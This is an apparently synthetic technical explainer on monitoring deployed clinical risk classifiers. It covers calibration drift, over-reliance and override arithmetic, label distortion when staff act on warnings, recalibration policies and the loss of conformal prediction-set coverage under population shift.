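# Monitoring a deployed classifier and the people who rely on it, with review triggers set in advance

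## What is monitored, and why model and human measures must be read together

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system in use to find out whether it still works as its owners intended. This section covers classifiers, statistical models that sort a case into one of a few categories, usually with a probability attached. Hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, banks to sort loan applications, and child-welfare agencies to rank reports of possible abuse. In these settings the classifier supplies an output, and a doctor, loan officer or caseworker makes the decision. The outputs can get worse, or people can come to use them badly, and an organisation that measures the outputs and their use separately can miss a serious decline in the resulting decisions.

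### One decision system and its vocabulary

A simple hospital case from Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, illustrates the definitions. A model estimates the probability that a patient about to be discharged will return, unplanned, within 30 days. The clinician sees the estimate and either books a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or sends the patient home without one. The model's output is "high risk" if the estimate is above a threshold and "low risk" otherwise. A clinician accepts a "high risk" output by booking the appointment and a "low risk" output by not booking one. The reference label, the outcome against which the hospital scores the output, is whether the patient came back.

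Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 500 patients with a score of 20%, about 100 should return. If 150 return, the true risk in that group is 30%, and a clinician who books appointments only above 25% is leaving out patients who should have them. The model may still rank patients in the right order even when its probabilities are wrong. Several formulas condense the comparison between predicted and observed rates into a single number.

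Some classifiers give a prediction set, a set of labels built to contain the true one at a stated rate. For the discharge model, the set might contain "returns", "does not return", or both if the data do not settle the case. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true label. If the developer promised 90% coverage and the hospital observes 82%, the set omits the true outcome for 18 patients in 100 instead of 10. A model that always gave both labels would have 100% coverage and help nobody, so coverage alone does not measure usefulness.

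Predictions go bad when the world moves away from the data on which the developer built the model. Write X for what the model receives about a patient and Y for the outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

- A shift in inputs (covariate shift) is a change in P(X), the mix of patients, while P(Y|X), the risk of a given patient, stays the same. An older population moves into the district.
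- A shift in outcome frequency (label shift) is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms look as they always did.
- A shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift) is a change in P(Y|X). A revised treatment protocol gives the same patient a different prospect.

The same work calls mixtures of these joint shifts, and regards them as the most realistic case and the hardest to diagnose.

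A change in outcome frequency damages calibration more than one might expect. By Bayes' rule, if only the base rate changes, every patient's odds are multiplied by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, so the ranking of patients stays the same but the model's probabilities become wrong. Suppose readmissions rise from 10% to 20% of discharges. The base odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A patient with a score of 20% has predicted odds of 0.25, but the true odds are now 0.5625, a probability of 36%.

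A shift indicator is any measure of such change since a reference period. Most indicators in use measure inputs or outputs, because those are available at once, but they are weak evidence on their own. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found that only two of its sources monitored the relation between inputs and outcomes, and warned that stable inputs do not guarantee a correct model. A detected shift can also be misinterpreted. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which confusing a shift in inputs with a shift in outcome frequency, and recalibrating for the wrong one, could make calibration worse.

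On the human side, the basic term is reliance, which is what people do with the output. Trust is an attitude that people report in questionnaires. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and separates the two. The distinction matters because someone may report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, and someone else may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output, and its rate is the share of correct outputs that people reject. The override rate is the share of all outputs that people reject or change.

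A review trigger is a condition, written down before launch, that requires a named person to investigate or act. An example is "If coverage over the last 500 labelled cases falls below 86%, the head of clinical quality opens a review within five working days." Statisticians who monitor factories have long worked this way. They plot a statistic over time, draw a control limit, and raise an alarm when the statistic crosses it. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm in a stated period when nothing has changed. The plan should also cover what to do after an alarm. *From model failure to system harm* lists changing the decision threshold, redesigning the workflow, adding staff, narrowing the group of patients for whom the hospital uses the model, and withdrawing it.

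### The arithmetic of accepted errors

Three numbers describe the discharge system on any given month. Let e be the model's error rate, u the rate at which clinicians reject right outputs, and o the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Every case then falls into one of four cells. The output is right and accepted, (1 − e)(1 − u); right and rejected, (1 − e)u; wrong and accepted, e·o; or wrong and rejected, e(1 − o). Overrides are the two cells with a rejection:

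override rate = (1 − e)u + e(1 − o)

The cell that does the harm which monitoring exists to prevent is the one where the model is wrong and the person goes along:

accepted-error rate = e · o

If e = 10%, u = 5% and o = 50% at launch, the model is right for 900 of 1,000 discharges and wrong for 100. Clinicians reject 45 of the correct outputs and 50 of the wrong ones. They therefore override the model in 9.5% of discharges and accept its errors in 5%.

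A year later the model's error rate has doubled to 20%. Clinicians still reject 5% of correct outputs, which is now 40 of 800. They accept 145 of the 200 wrong outputs (72.5%) and reject the other 55. The total is 95 overrides, so the override rate is still 9.5%, but accepted errors have risen from 5% to 14.5% of all outputs.

The figure of 72.5% can arise without any change in the clinicians' behaviour. Suppose they still catch half of the 100 errors of the old sort and so accept 50. They cannot recognise the 100 new errors, so they treat them like correct outputs, rejecting 5% and accepting 95. In total, they accept 145 of the 200 errors, or 72.5%. Whenever new errors look like correct answers to the people who receive them, the override rate stays the same, however many new errors there are.

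In a third state, the model performs as well as it did at launch, but clinicians have become worse at telling its correct outputs from its wrong ones.

| State | Model error (e) | Right outputs rejected (u) | Wrong outputs accepted (o) | Override rate | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Model has declined | 20% | 5% | 72.5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
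| Human judgement has declined | 10% | 8.3% | 80% | 9.5% | 8% |

A hospital that monitored only overrides would see a rate of 9.5% in every row. One that monitored only model accuracy would detect the doubled error rate but could not tell how many errors clinicians had accepted, because a 20% error rate is compatible with any accepted-error rate from zero (clinicians catch every error) to 20% (they catch none). It would also miss the decline in human judgement. In a two-way decision like this one, rejecting a correct output is also a mistake, so when human judgement declines the hospital gets 15.5% of cases wrong (8% accepted errors plus 7.5% rejected correct outputs), compared with 10% if it accepted every output.

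The error rate and the override rate together set bounds on how often clinicians accept wrong outputs. If clinicians override 9.5% of outputs and the model is wrong in 20% of cases, they must have accepted wrong outputs in at least 10.5% of cases. At launch, when the override rate was the same but the error rate was 10%, they accepted wrong outputs in between 0.5% and 10% of cases. Accepted errors must therefore have increased, and the hospital can tell this without examining a single override in detail. To see the decline in human judgement, however, it has to sort its overrides by whether the model was right. Raees and Papangelis found agreement rates in eight of their 22 experiments and switching rates in eight, but neither measure distinguishes accepting good advice from accepting bad advice.

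### Whether people notice

All this matters more because clinicians may not notice when a model declines, and so may not become more careful. The experimental evidence suggests that they would first need to be told the correct answers for past cases.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chat assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. These percentages will not apply to a discharge model, because a chat assistant argues for its answers and a risk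 score does not. But the benefit of a good track record was not statistically significantly greater for the chat assistant than for a bare one-line hint, which is much closer to what a classifier provides. Similarly, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, people without information about an AI adviser's quality switched to its answer at similar rates whether it was poor, middling or good.

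People adapt slowly even to a large, sudden decline, which is easier to notice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. The share of good final moves dropped from 0.696 to 0.208 over the next five trials and recovered to 0.328 over the five after that. The players' unaided choices showed no comparable change, so the loss came from the advice. Liu also found that professionals' accuracy on five dermatology cases fell from 0.510 to 0.439 after misleading advice. The fall in the hospital example, from 90% right to 80%, is much harder to notice than the one in the chess experiment.

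*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how high o can go. It examined 122 items on which the model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's candidate answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not, but their accuracy on those 76 items was no lower than that of people without help. Some of them would presumably have made the same mistake alone. Accepting a wrong output therefore does not prove that the output caused the error, and some researchers count only cases in which the person at first disagreed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance in this way, as switching to a wrong prediction. This measure better isolates the output's influence, but it requires a record of the person's judgement before they saw the output, which many workplaces do not have. It also cannot be used in the identity above, because o counts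 every wrong output that passes.

### How NIST divides the field

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4), the most prominent recent survey of the subject, separates monitoring the model from monitoring the people who use it. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Human-factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, including whether the system is transparent to them. The other four categories cover infrastructure, security, compliance and large-scale social effects.

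Calibration, coverage and model error would fall under functionality, and override and acceptance rates under human factors. The accepted-error rate is calculated by multiplying one number from each category, so if an organisation gave the categories to separate teams, neither might be responsible for it. Rao and colleagues do acknowledge that the categories overlap, and one remark they use to illustrate human-factors monitoring mentions joint human-AI performance over time.

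The publication's evidence comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The publication reports over 250 attendees, but its three headcounts (33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 at a larger meeting) total 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. These sources are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they don't show how often deployed systems fail. The publication focuses on generative AI, though it notes in a footnote that the concepts are relevant to other machine learning.

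It lists "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" among the gaps. One workshop attendee said that the loop between the human layer and the system layer was something "we're not thinking about enough", and another asked how to document changes in users' behaviour as they get used to a system. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers' content, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect. However, the entry on feedback loops is thin. Most of it concerns collecting comments from the public and customers and comparing tests before and after launch, and it offers no measure that combines model error with human response. Under functionality, attendees asked for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but without specifying values.

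### Late labels, altered labels and small samples

Using the identity requires e and o, and measuring either one requires reference labels. These labels are hard to get in practice, for reasons common to almost every field.

**Labels arrive late.** A readmission label takes 30 days by definition. A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month will make another 1,000 decisions before it can finish scoring the first 1,000, and in the state where the model has declined, 145 of the later decisions are accepted errors. One response is to use a substitute label that is available sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a medical imaging scheme in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, for comparison with the classifier's output. Substitute labels can also be wrong. If a classifier with two possible outputs is wrong in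 10% of cases and the substitute label is independently wrong in 5%, the two will disagree in 14% of cases (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05), and someone who treated the substitute as the truth would conclude that the model had declined.

**Clinicians' decisions change the labels.** The discharge model is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return if nobody did anything. Clinicians book appointments for all 100, which keeps 20 of the 60 at home, so only 40 return. The share of flagged patients who return (the positive predictive value) is then 40%, when it would have been 60% without the appointments. Feng and colleagues show that the model looks better than it is for patients with a low-risk output, for instance because a worried clinician books appointments for some of them anyway and they stay well.

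The human measures are distorted too. The flags for the 20 patients whom the appointments kept at home are recorded as wrong, so the clinicians who accepted them appear to have over-relied on the model. A hospital that took this at face value might urge its staff to be more sceptical of the model and so undo the benefit.

As a partial remedy, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers evaluating a septic shock model only on patients who received standard care, since nobody can know how the patients given antibiotics would have fared without them. But clinicians chose whom to treat partly based on the model's score, so the untreated patients are not a representative sample, and the analyst has to correct for this or show that it doesn't distort the results. Assigning the intervention at random would solve the problem, but hardly any hospital would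 do that for septic shock, though it may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment. A related difficulty is that some patients may never get a label. For example, if only patients with a positive test have a biopsy, the missed cancers among the rest stay unknown.

**Over-reliance is measured on small samples.** It is a rate over wrong outputs, and a good model produces few of them. At launch, 1,000 discharges yield 100 wrong outputs, and an observed o of 50% has a 95% margin of about ten percentage points either way. A smaller hospital with 200 discharges has 20 wrong outputs and a margin of about 22 points, almost as large as the difference between 50% and 72.5%. A change in the accepted-error rate is easier to detect because the rate's denominator includes every case. In those 200 discharges, the hospital would expect 10 accepted errors at launch and 29 after the model's decline, a difference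 that chance would very rarely produce. However, the hospital could not tell from a count of 29 alone whether to look at the model or at the staff.

Override rates become less reliable as the data are divided into smaller groups. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends breaking them down by specialty, ward, seniority and role, because a senior specialist who rejects most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may have quite different problems. This is sensible, but it soon leaves only a handful of wrong outputs per group. Even in the dermatology experiment that Liu reanalysed, only five of the 24 cases each participant saw came with wrong advice. A participant who accepts wrong advice half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of accepting it in all five cases, so among 200 such participants, about six would do so by chance and seem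 more credulous than they are.

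## Calibration drift in hospital risk models

A hospital risk model can keep ranking patients correctly by risk for years while its predicted probabilities become less accurate. Analysts commonly use five measures of calibration to check for this drift, and each can miss an error that another would detect.

### Five measures and their blind spots

Suppose the discharge model scores 1,000 patients, who fall into three groups:

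| Score | Patients | Expected returns | Observed returns | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 35 | 7% |
| 15% | 400 | 60 | 60 | 15% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 25 | 25% |

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted probabilities. With y equal to 1 for a patient who returns and 0 otherwise,

O/E = Σy / Σp

Here the ratio is 120/120 = 1, a perfect result, although 600 of the 1,000 patients have a wrong score. The low scores are too low, the high ones are too high, and the errors cancel. The ratio's advantage is that it needs few labels. Its 95% margin is roughly 2/√O, so 100 events give a margin of about 20% and 400 events give about 10%. A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month and a 10% readmission rate needs four months of discharges to collect 400 events.

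The calibration intercept makes the same comparison in log odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The analyst fits

logit P(y = 1) = α + logit(p)

and α is the amount to add to every patient's log odds so that the average prediction matches the event rate. *Perioperative risk scores* uses the older name "calibration-in-the-large" and notes that the value is positive when events are more frequent than predicted. In the example α is 0. It has the same blind spot as the ratio and needs about as many events.

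The calibration slope, β, comes from a second equation, which lets the predictions stretch or shrink:

logit P(y = 1) = α′ + β · logit(p)

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. In the example β is 0.55, give or take 0.2. Halving that margin would take about 480 events, four times as many. The slope cannot detect an error that affects everyone equally. If every patient's odds halved in a well-calibrated model, β would still be 1. Stevens and Poppe, in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, found that the paper that proposed the statistic described it as a measure of "spread" and did not use the word calibration. The second equation has its own intercept, α′, which is −0.83 in the example even though α is 0. Analysts call both α and α′ the "calibration intercept".

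Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between observed and predicted rates, weighting each group k by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |o_k − p_k|

This gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 = 3 percentage points, so the measure includes the errors that cancelled in the ratio. It does not show their direction, and it depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Small samples also inflate the ECE. If 1,000 patients all have a true risk of 10% and the analyst splits them into ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 2.4 points by chance alone. Reducing this error to one point takes about 5,700 patients and 570 events.

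The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. In the example, it is 0.105. Correct probabilities for the three groups would lower it only to 0.102, and a useless model that gave everyone 12% would score 0.106. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only a small part of the score, and an analyst would need roughly 3,500 events to distinguish that part from chance. The score also improves whenever the outcome becomes rarer, regardless of calibration.

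These event counts are approximate and depend on how widely a model's scores are spread. Plotting observed against predicted risk over the whole range shows more than any single number, but *Calibration*, an article from the STRATOS initiative's group on prediction models, says such calibration curves need "sufficiently large samples".

### Ten years of Veterans Affairs admissions

Much of what researchers know about the pace of drift comes from models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven regression and machine-learning methods on national records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The researchers trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to and including 2012. Discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, held fairly steady, with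 a c-statistic of roughly 0.75. The c-statistic is the chance that a patient who develops the injury has a higher score than one who does not. Calibration worsened for all seven models, which increasingly overestimated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises the study.

Over the same years the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81. Its Brier score would still have improved (from 0.071 to 0.058 if it predicted 7.7% for every patient), so the model would have appeared to be getting better to a hospital that tracked only that score. The patients were also getting older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. Changes like these can push predictions up while outcomes improve, as happened with EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart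 surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

Davis found that random forests and neural networks lost calibration more slowly than regressions, and concluded that regressions need more frequent checks. However, one penalised regression for 30-day mortality drifted about as little as the random forest. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) computed the mortality models' ratio, intercept, slope and calibration curve for each three-month period.

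After measuring the drift, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, devised a test that chooses between leaving a model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it, and that accounts for the uncertainty of a small updating sample. A new intercept is enough if only the event rate has changed, but the hospital has to refit the model if the relationship between the predictors and the outcome has changed. The test's choice can depend on how much recent data it uses. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, a test of this kind selected a full refit on 5 of 24 occasions when it used one quarter of data, on none when it used two quarters, and on 5 when it used four. At every window length, it most often selected no update.

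That leaves the question of when to run the test. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, replaced the fixed schedule with continuous detection, which works in three steps:

1. The system keeps a running calibration curve. As each patient's outcome arrives, it adjusts the curve slightly towards that outcome (online stochastic gradient descent).
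2. It tracks how far the model's predictions lie from the curve, over a window of recent patients whose length adapts. The window grows while the error is stable. When the newer part has a clearly larger error than the older part, the system drops the older patients and raises an alarm.
3. It passes the remaining window to the analysts as data for updating the model.

The third step addresses the problem of recalibrating on data from both before and after a change. If the observed-to-expected ratio fell from 1 to 0.7 halfway through the recalibration data, the correction would aim at about 0.85 and leave half the error in place. In simulations, Davis and colleagues found that the windows consisted mainly of data from after the drift began. Cumulative-sum charts, discussed again with the NHS chest X-rays, can also detect gradual change.

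*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a simpler scheme with a fixed window. The models predicted 28-day survival for patients admitted with COVID-19 in New York during the first pandemic waves. The system checked calibration over the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model when miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated versions always outperformed the originals for all three model types.

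### Missing inputs as an early sign

The VA kidney models ran on stored records. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) instead followed four anonymised systems in live use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D predicted bad outcomes from scans. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) in the table is the same measure as the c-statistic.

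| System | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

In systems A and B, the calibration slope fell by 0.13 within six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently degraded first, but system D fits that description poorly. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when the confidence interval for its slope still included 1, and it ended with the largest loss of discrimination of the four systems. Recalibration could not have repaired that loss, because it does not change how patients are ranked.

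The direction of the errors is less clear than the table suggests, because Kopanitsa does not specify which equation System A's later intercept of −0.36 comes from. If it is α from the first equation above, the model was overestimating risk, and the true odds were about 30% lower than predicted. If it is α′, fitted together with the slope of 0.71, a patient with a score of 9% had a true risk of about 12%, and the model was underestimating it.

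The study's most useful finding concerns possible warning signs that can be monitored without labels. Kopanitsa regressed the calibration slope on several of these, all scaled to the same units. For System A, the coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs (fields that were empty when the model ran), −0.35 for late data, and −0.05 for shifts in patient demographics, which was indistinguishable from zero. The fields most often missing in A and B were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished staff notes. A model that runs before blood results arrive has less information, even if the patient population hasn't changed. Earlier research supports this mechanism. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites work by Luijken and colleagues in which changes in how staff measured a predictor caused miscalibration in nine real examples.

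Still, these are associations in one organisation, and two things that both worsen over two years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The pooled analysis includes a term for time, but that only partly addresses the problem. Population change also had little chance to show an effect, since the frequency of System A's outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. In the VA data, where the event rate fell by a fifth, overprediction did track the falling rate, so a hospital should watch both missing inputs and population change. Kopanitsa found missing inputs most informative for System A, where they give the smallest head start because labels arrived within one to three days. System C's labels took two to eight weeks, but its coefficient was weaker, at −0.24.

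Kopanitsa had logs of how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts for A and B only. These responses showed no clear link with calibration (coefficients of −0.07 and −0.06, with intervals that include zero). That would be expected if staff kept overriding alerts at the same rate while a model declined, as in the earlier arithmetic of accepted errors, but the study did not measure reliance directly, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

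### Recalibrating, retraining or leaving the model alone

A hospital that detects drift has to decide how much to spend on correcting it. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans, so the figures are only illustrative for hospitals. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and followed it through the nine yearly cohorts from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that a retraining costs 5 units and a recalibration 1.

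The first policy never changed the model. The second recalibrated it every year on the previous year's outcomes, using isotonic regression, which maps old scores to new probabilities without reordering them. The third retrained it every year on the last three years of data. The fourth did nothing if the inputs had shifted little, recalibrated the model if they had shifted moderately and ECE was above a limit, and retrained it if they had shifted severely. After a severe shift, it also recalibrated the model if ECE or AUROC was past its limit. Volatility in the table is the sum of the average absolute yearly changes in AUROC and ECE.

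| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the triggered policy had the lowest volatility at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. For decisions that depend on a threshold, ECE matters more, and the triggered policy's ECE was hardly better than that of no updates. A variant with one fewer recalibration cost 11 units and had a mean ECE of 0.026 with the same AUROC, but Rahman and Tabassum rejected it because its volatility was higher. Low volatility is a doubtful goal in itself, since a model that is equally wrong every year has no volatility.

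The comparison also favours the triggered policy, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds on the same nine years on which they scored it. The confidence intervals for volatility overlap. The listed actions, one retraining and two recalibrations, add up to 7 units, so the stated cost of 12 makes sense only if it includes the initial training, which they did not charge to the policy without updates. The experiment also gives each policy the previous year's outcomes in time for the next decision, but real lenders often wait longer.

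In the experiment, recalibration cut the calibration error by a quarter but did not improve the ranking, while retraining improved both. Recalibration would have fixed most of the problem with little effort for the VA kidney models, whose ranking had not worsened, but System D needed more than recalibration.

### When staff act on the warnings

All of these methods assume that the model should match the observed outcomes, but staff who act on warnings change those outcomes, as with the readmission labels. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a diagnostic algorithm called T-MACS, notes that deploying a model is enough to change the relation between predictors and outcomes, which degrades the model.

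The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model correctly predicts what would happen without a warning, and that E of the patients it flags would have the event. Staff act on a share a of the warnings, chosen without regard to risk, and acting cuts a patient's risk by a fraction r. The patients whose warnings staff ignore contribute (1 − a)E events and the others a(1 − r)E, so among flagged patients

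O/E = (1 − a) + a(1 − r) = 1 − a·r

If acting halves the risk (r = 0.5) and staff act on half the warnings (a = 0.5), the ratio is 0.75. If staff come to act on 90% of them, it falls to 0.55. A monitor that tracks the ratio would then report a serious decline in calibration, even though the model has not changed and more patients are getting effective care. The monitor can also miss a real decline. If a is 0.5 and the patients' untreated risk rises by a third, the ratio returns to 1, and the model appears perfectly calibrated even though it now underestimates that risk.

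The slope also changes, because staff act mainly on high scores. If a well-calibrated model scores 900 patients at 5% and flags 100 at 40%, then with r = 0.5, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the slope from 0.83 to 0.66. System A's slope fell from 0.88 to 0.71 between its first six months and the later period. Systems A and B, which used an escalation list and an alert to prompt staff to act, also had the largest declines in slope. Growing reliance could therefore explain some of what Kopanitsa observed. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a model's influence can contaminate its labels, but the study has no treatment data that could separate this effect from that of missing inputs. The VA kidney models don't have this problem because no clinician was acting on their scores.

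Recalibrating a model to outcomes that its own warnings have changed can hurt patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have an untreated risk of 40%, the model correctly predicts 40%, and the warning threshold is 25%. Staff act on 90% of the warnings and halve the risk for those patients, so 220 patients have the event. An analyst sees a rate of 22% where the model predicted 40% and recalibrates these scores to 22%. The scores now fall below the threshold, so the warnings stop. If nobody acts without a warning, 400 patients have the event, 180 more than before. The next recalibration would return the scores to 40% and restart the warnings, and an automatic updating rule could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

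The first remedy is to log what staff did after each warning and when they did it. The log gives the value of *a* directly. If a trial has established *r*, the analyst can compare the observed ratio with 1 − *a*·*r* instead of with 1. With *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, a ratio of 0.55 is no cause for concern. If *r* is 0.3, the ratio should be 0.73, and a ratio of 0.55 means the model overestimates untreated risk. The conclusion depends heavily on *r*, which few hospitals will know precisely.

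Withholding a random sample of warnings avoids the need to know r, because the patients in the sample receive the care they would have had without the model. Even where this is acceptable, as it may be for follow-up appointments, some patients will have events that a warning would have prevented. To observe 100 events among patients with a 40% risk, a hospital must withhold 250 warnings. If staff would have acted on 90% of them and halved those patients' risk, the warnings would have prevented about 45 of the 100 events. Running the model in shadow mode before launch, on live cases but without showing staff its output, provides a less harmful baseline, but that baseline becomes outdated as patients and practice change.

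If a hospital cannot withhold warnings, the analyst must rely on the untreated patients and correct for how staff selected them. The usual method weights each untreated patient by the inverse of the probability that staff would leave a similar patient untreated. If staff act on 90% of patients of a certain kind, each untreated one counts as ten. The estimate then depends on a few patients, and it will be wrong if clinicians based their treatment decisions on something they saw at the bedside but did not record.

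## Coverage loss in medical triage, and tests that can be checked after every case

If a classifier gives prediction sets, the hospital also has to monitor their coverage. The usual method, split conformal prediction, guarantees coverage at a chosen rate, but only on average and only while new patients resemble earlier ones. In one medical study from 2026, coverage collapsed when the patients changed. In another, coverage stayed at 91% while the system cleared four in ten of the patients it was most important to catch.

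### From probabilities to prediction sets

Suppose the developer of the discharge model wants sets with 90% coverage, so the permitted error rate α is 10%. The developer takes n labelled patients from outside the training data, the calibration set, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Give each calibration patient a score for how badly the model's probability fits the true label. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the true label. If the model put the risk of return at 30%, the score is 0.7 for a patient who returned and 0.3 for one who did not.
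2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 patients, q is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible label would have, and put every label with a score of q or less into the set.

If q is 0.7, a patient with a 20% risk gets a set containing only "does not return", because "returns" scores 0.8. A patient with a 50% risk gets both labels, since each scores 0.5. If q were 0.4, that patient would get an empty set.

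The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration patients and the new patient were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls among the lowest 90 with 90% probability. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. It no longer holds if the patient population changes or staff start recording the inputs differently.

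The guarantee also covers all patients together, which can hide a failure in the class that matters. With a readmission rate of 10%, a rule that always gave "does not return" would have 90% coverage overall and 0% among the patients who came back. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, derive the general limit. If a share π of patients have the event and overall coverage is at least 1 − α, then

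coverage among events ≥ 1 − α/π

or zero if that is negative. At 90% overall coverage, the floor is 80% for an event that affects half the patients and zero for one that affects a tenth of them.

### Kidney disease: confident sets that were mostly wrong

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) trained five classifiers on data from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5% of the 400 patients had chronic kidney disease. It calibrated the prediction sets for 90% coverage on 60 patients and tested them on another 61. It then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7% of whom had the disease.

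| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Single-label sets, Boston | Empty sets, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 47% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% | 1% |

A set with one label can look like a clear answer and still be wrong. The logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label and was right for 23 of the 97. Exactly 23 patients had the disease, so labelling everyone as ill would give the same result. Eniolade warns against reading single-label rates without coverage, but his own deployment checklist gives points for a single-label rate of 70% or more, and four of the five models met that threshold.

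Empty prediction sets gave some warning of coverage loss, and a hospital can count them before any labels arrive. With XGBoost, they rose from 3% of patients in Vellore to 53% in Boston. But the logistic regression produced none, so a hospital should investigate a rise in empty sets without assuming that coverage has held when there are none.

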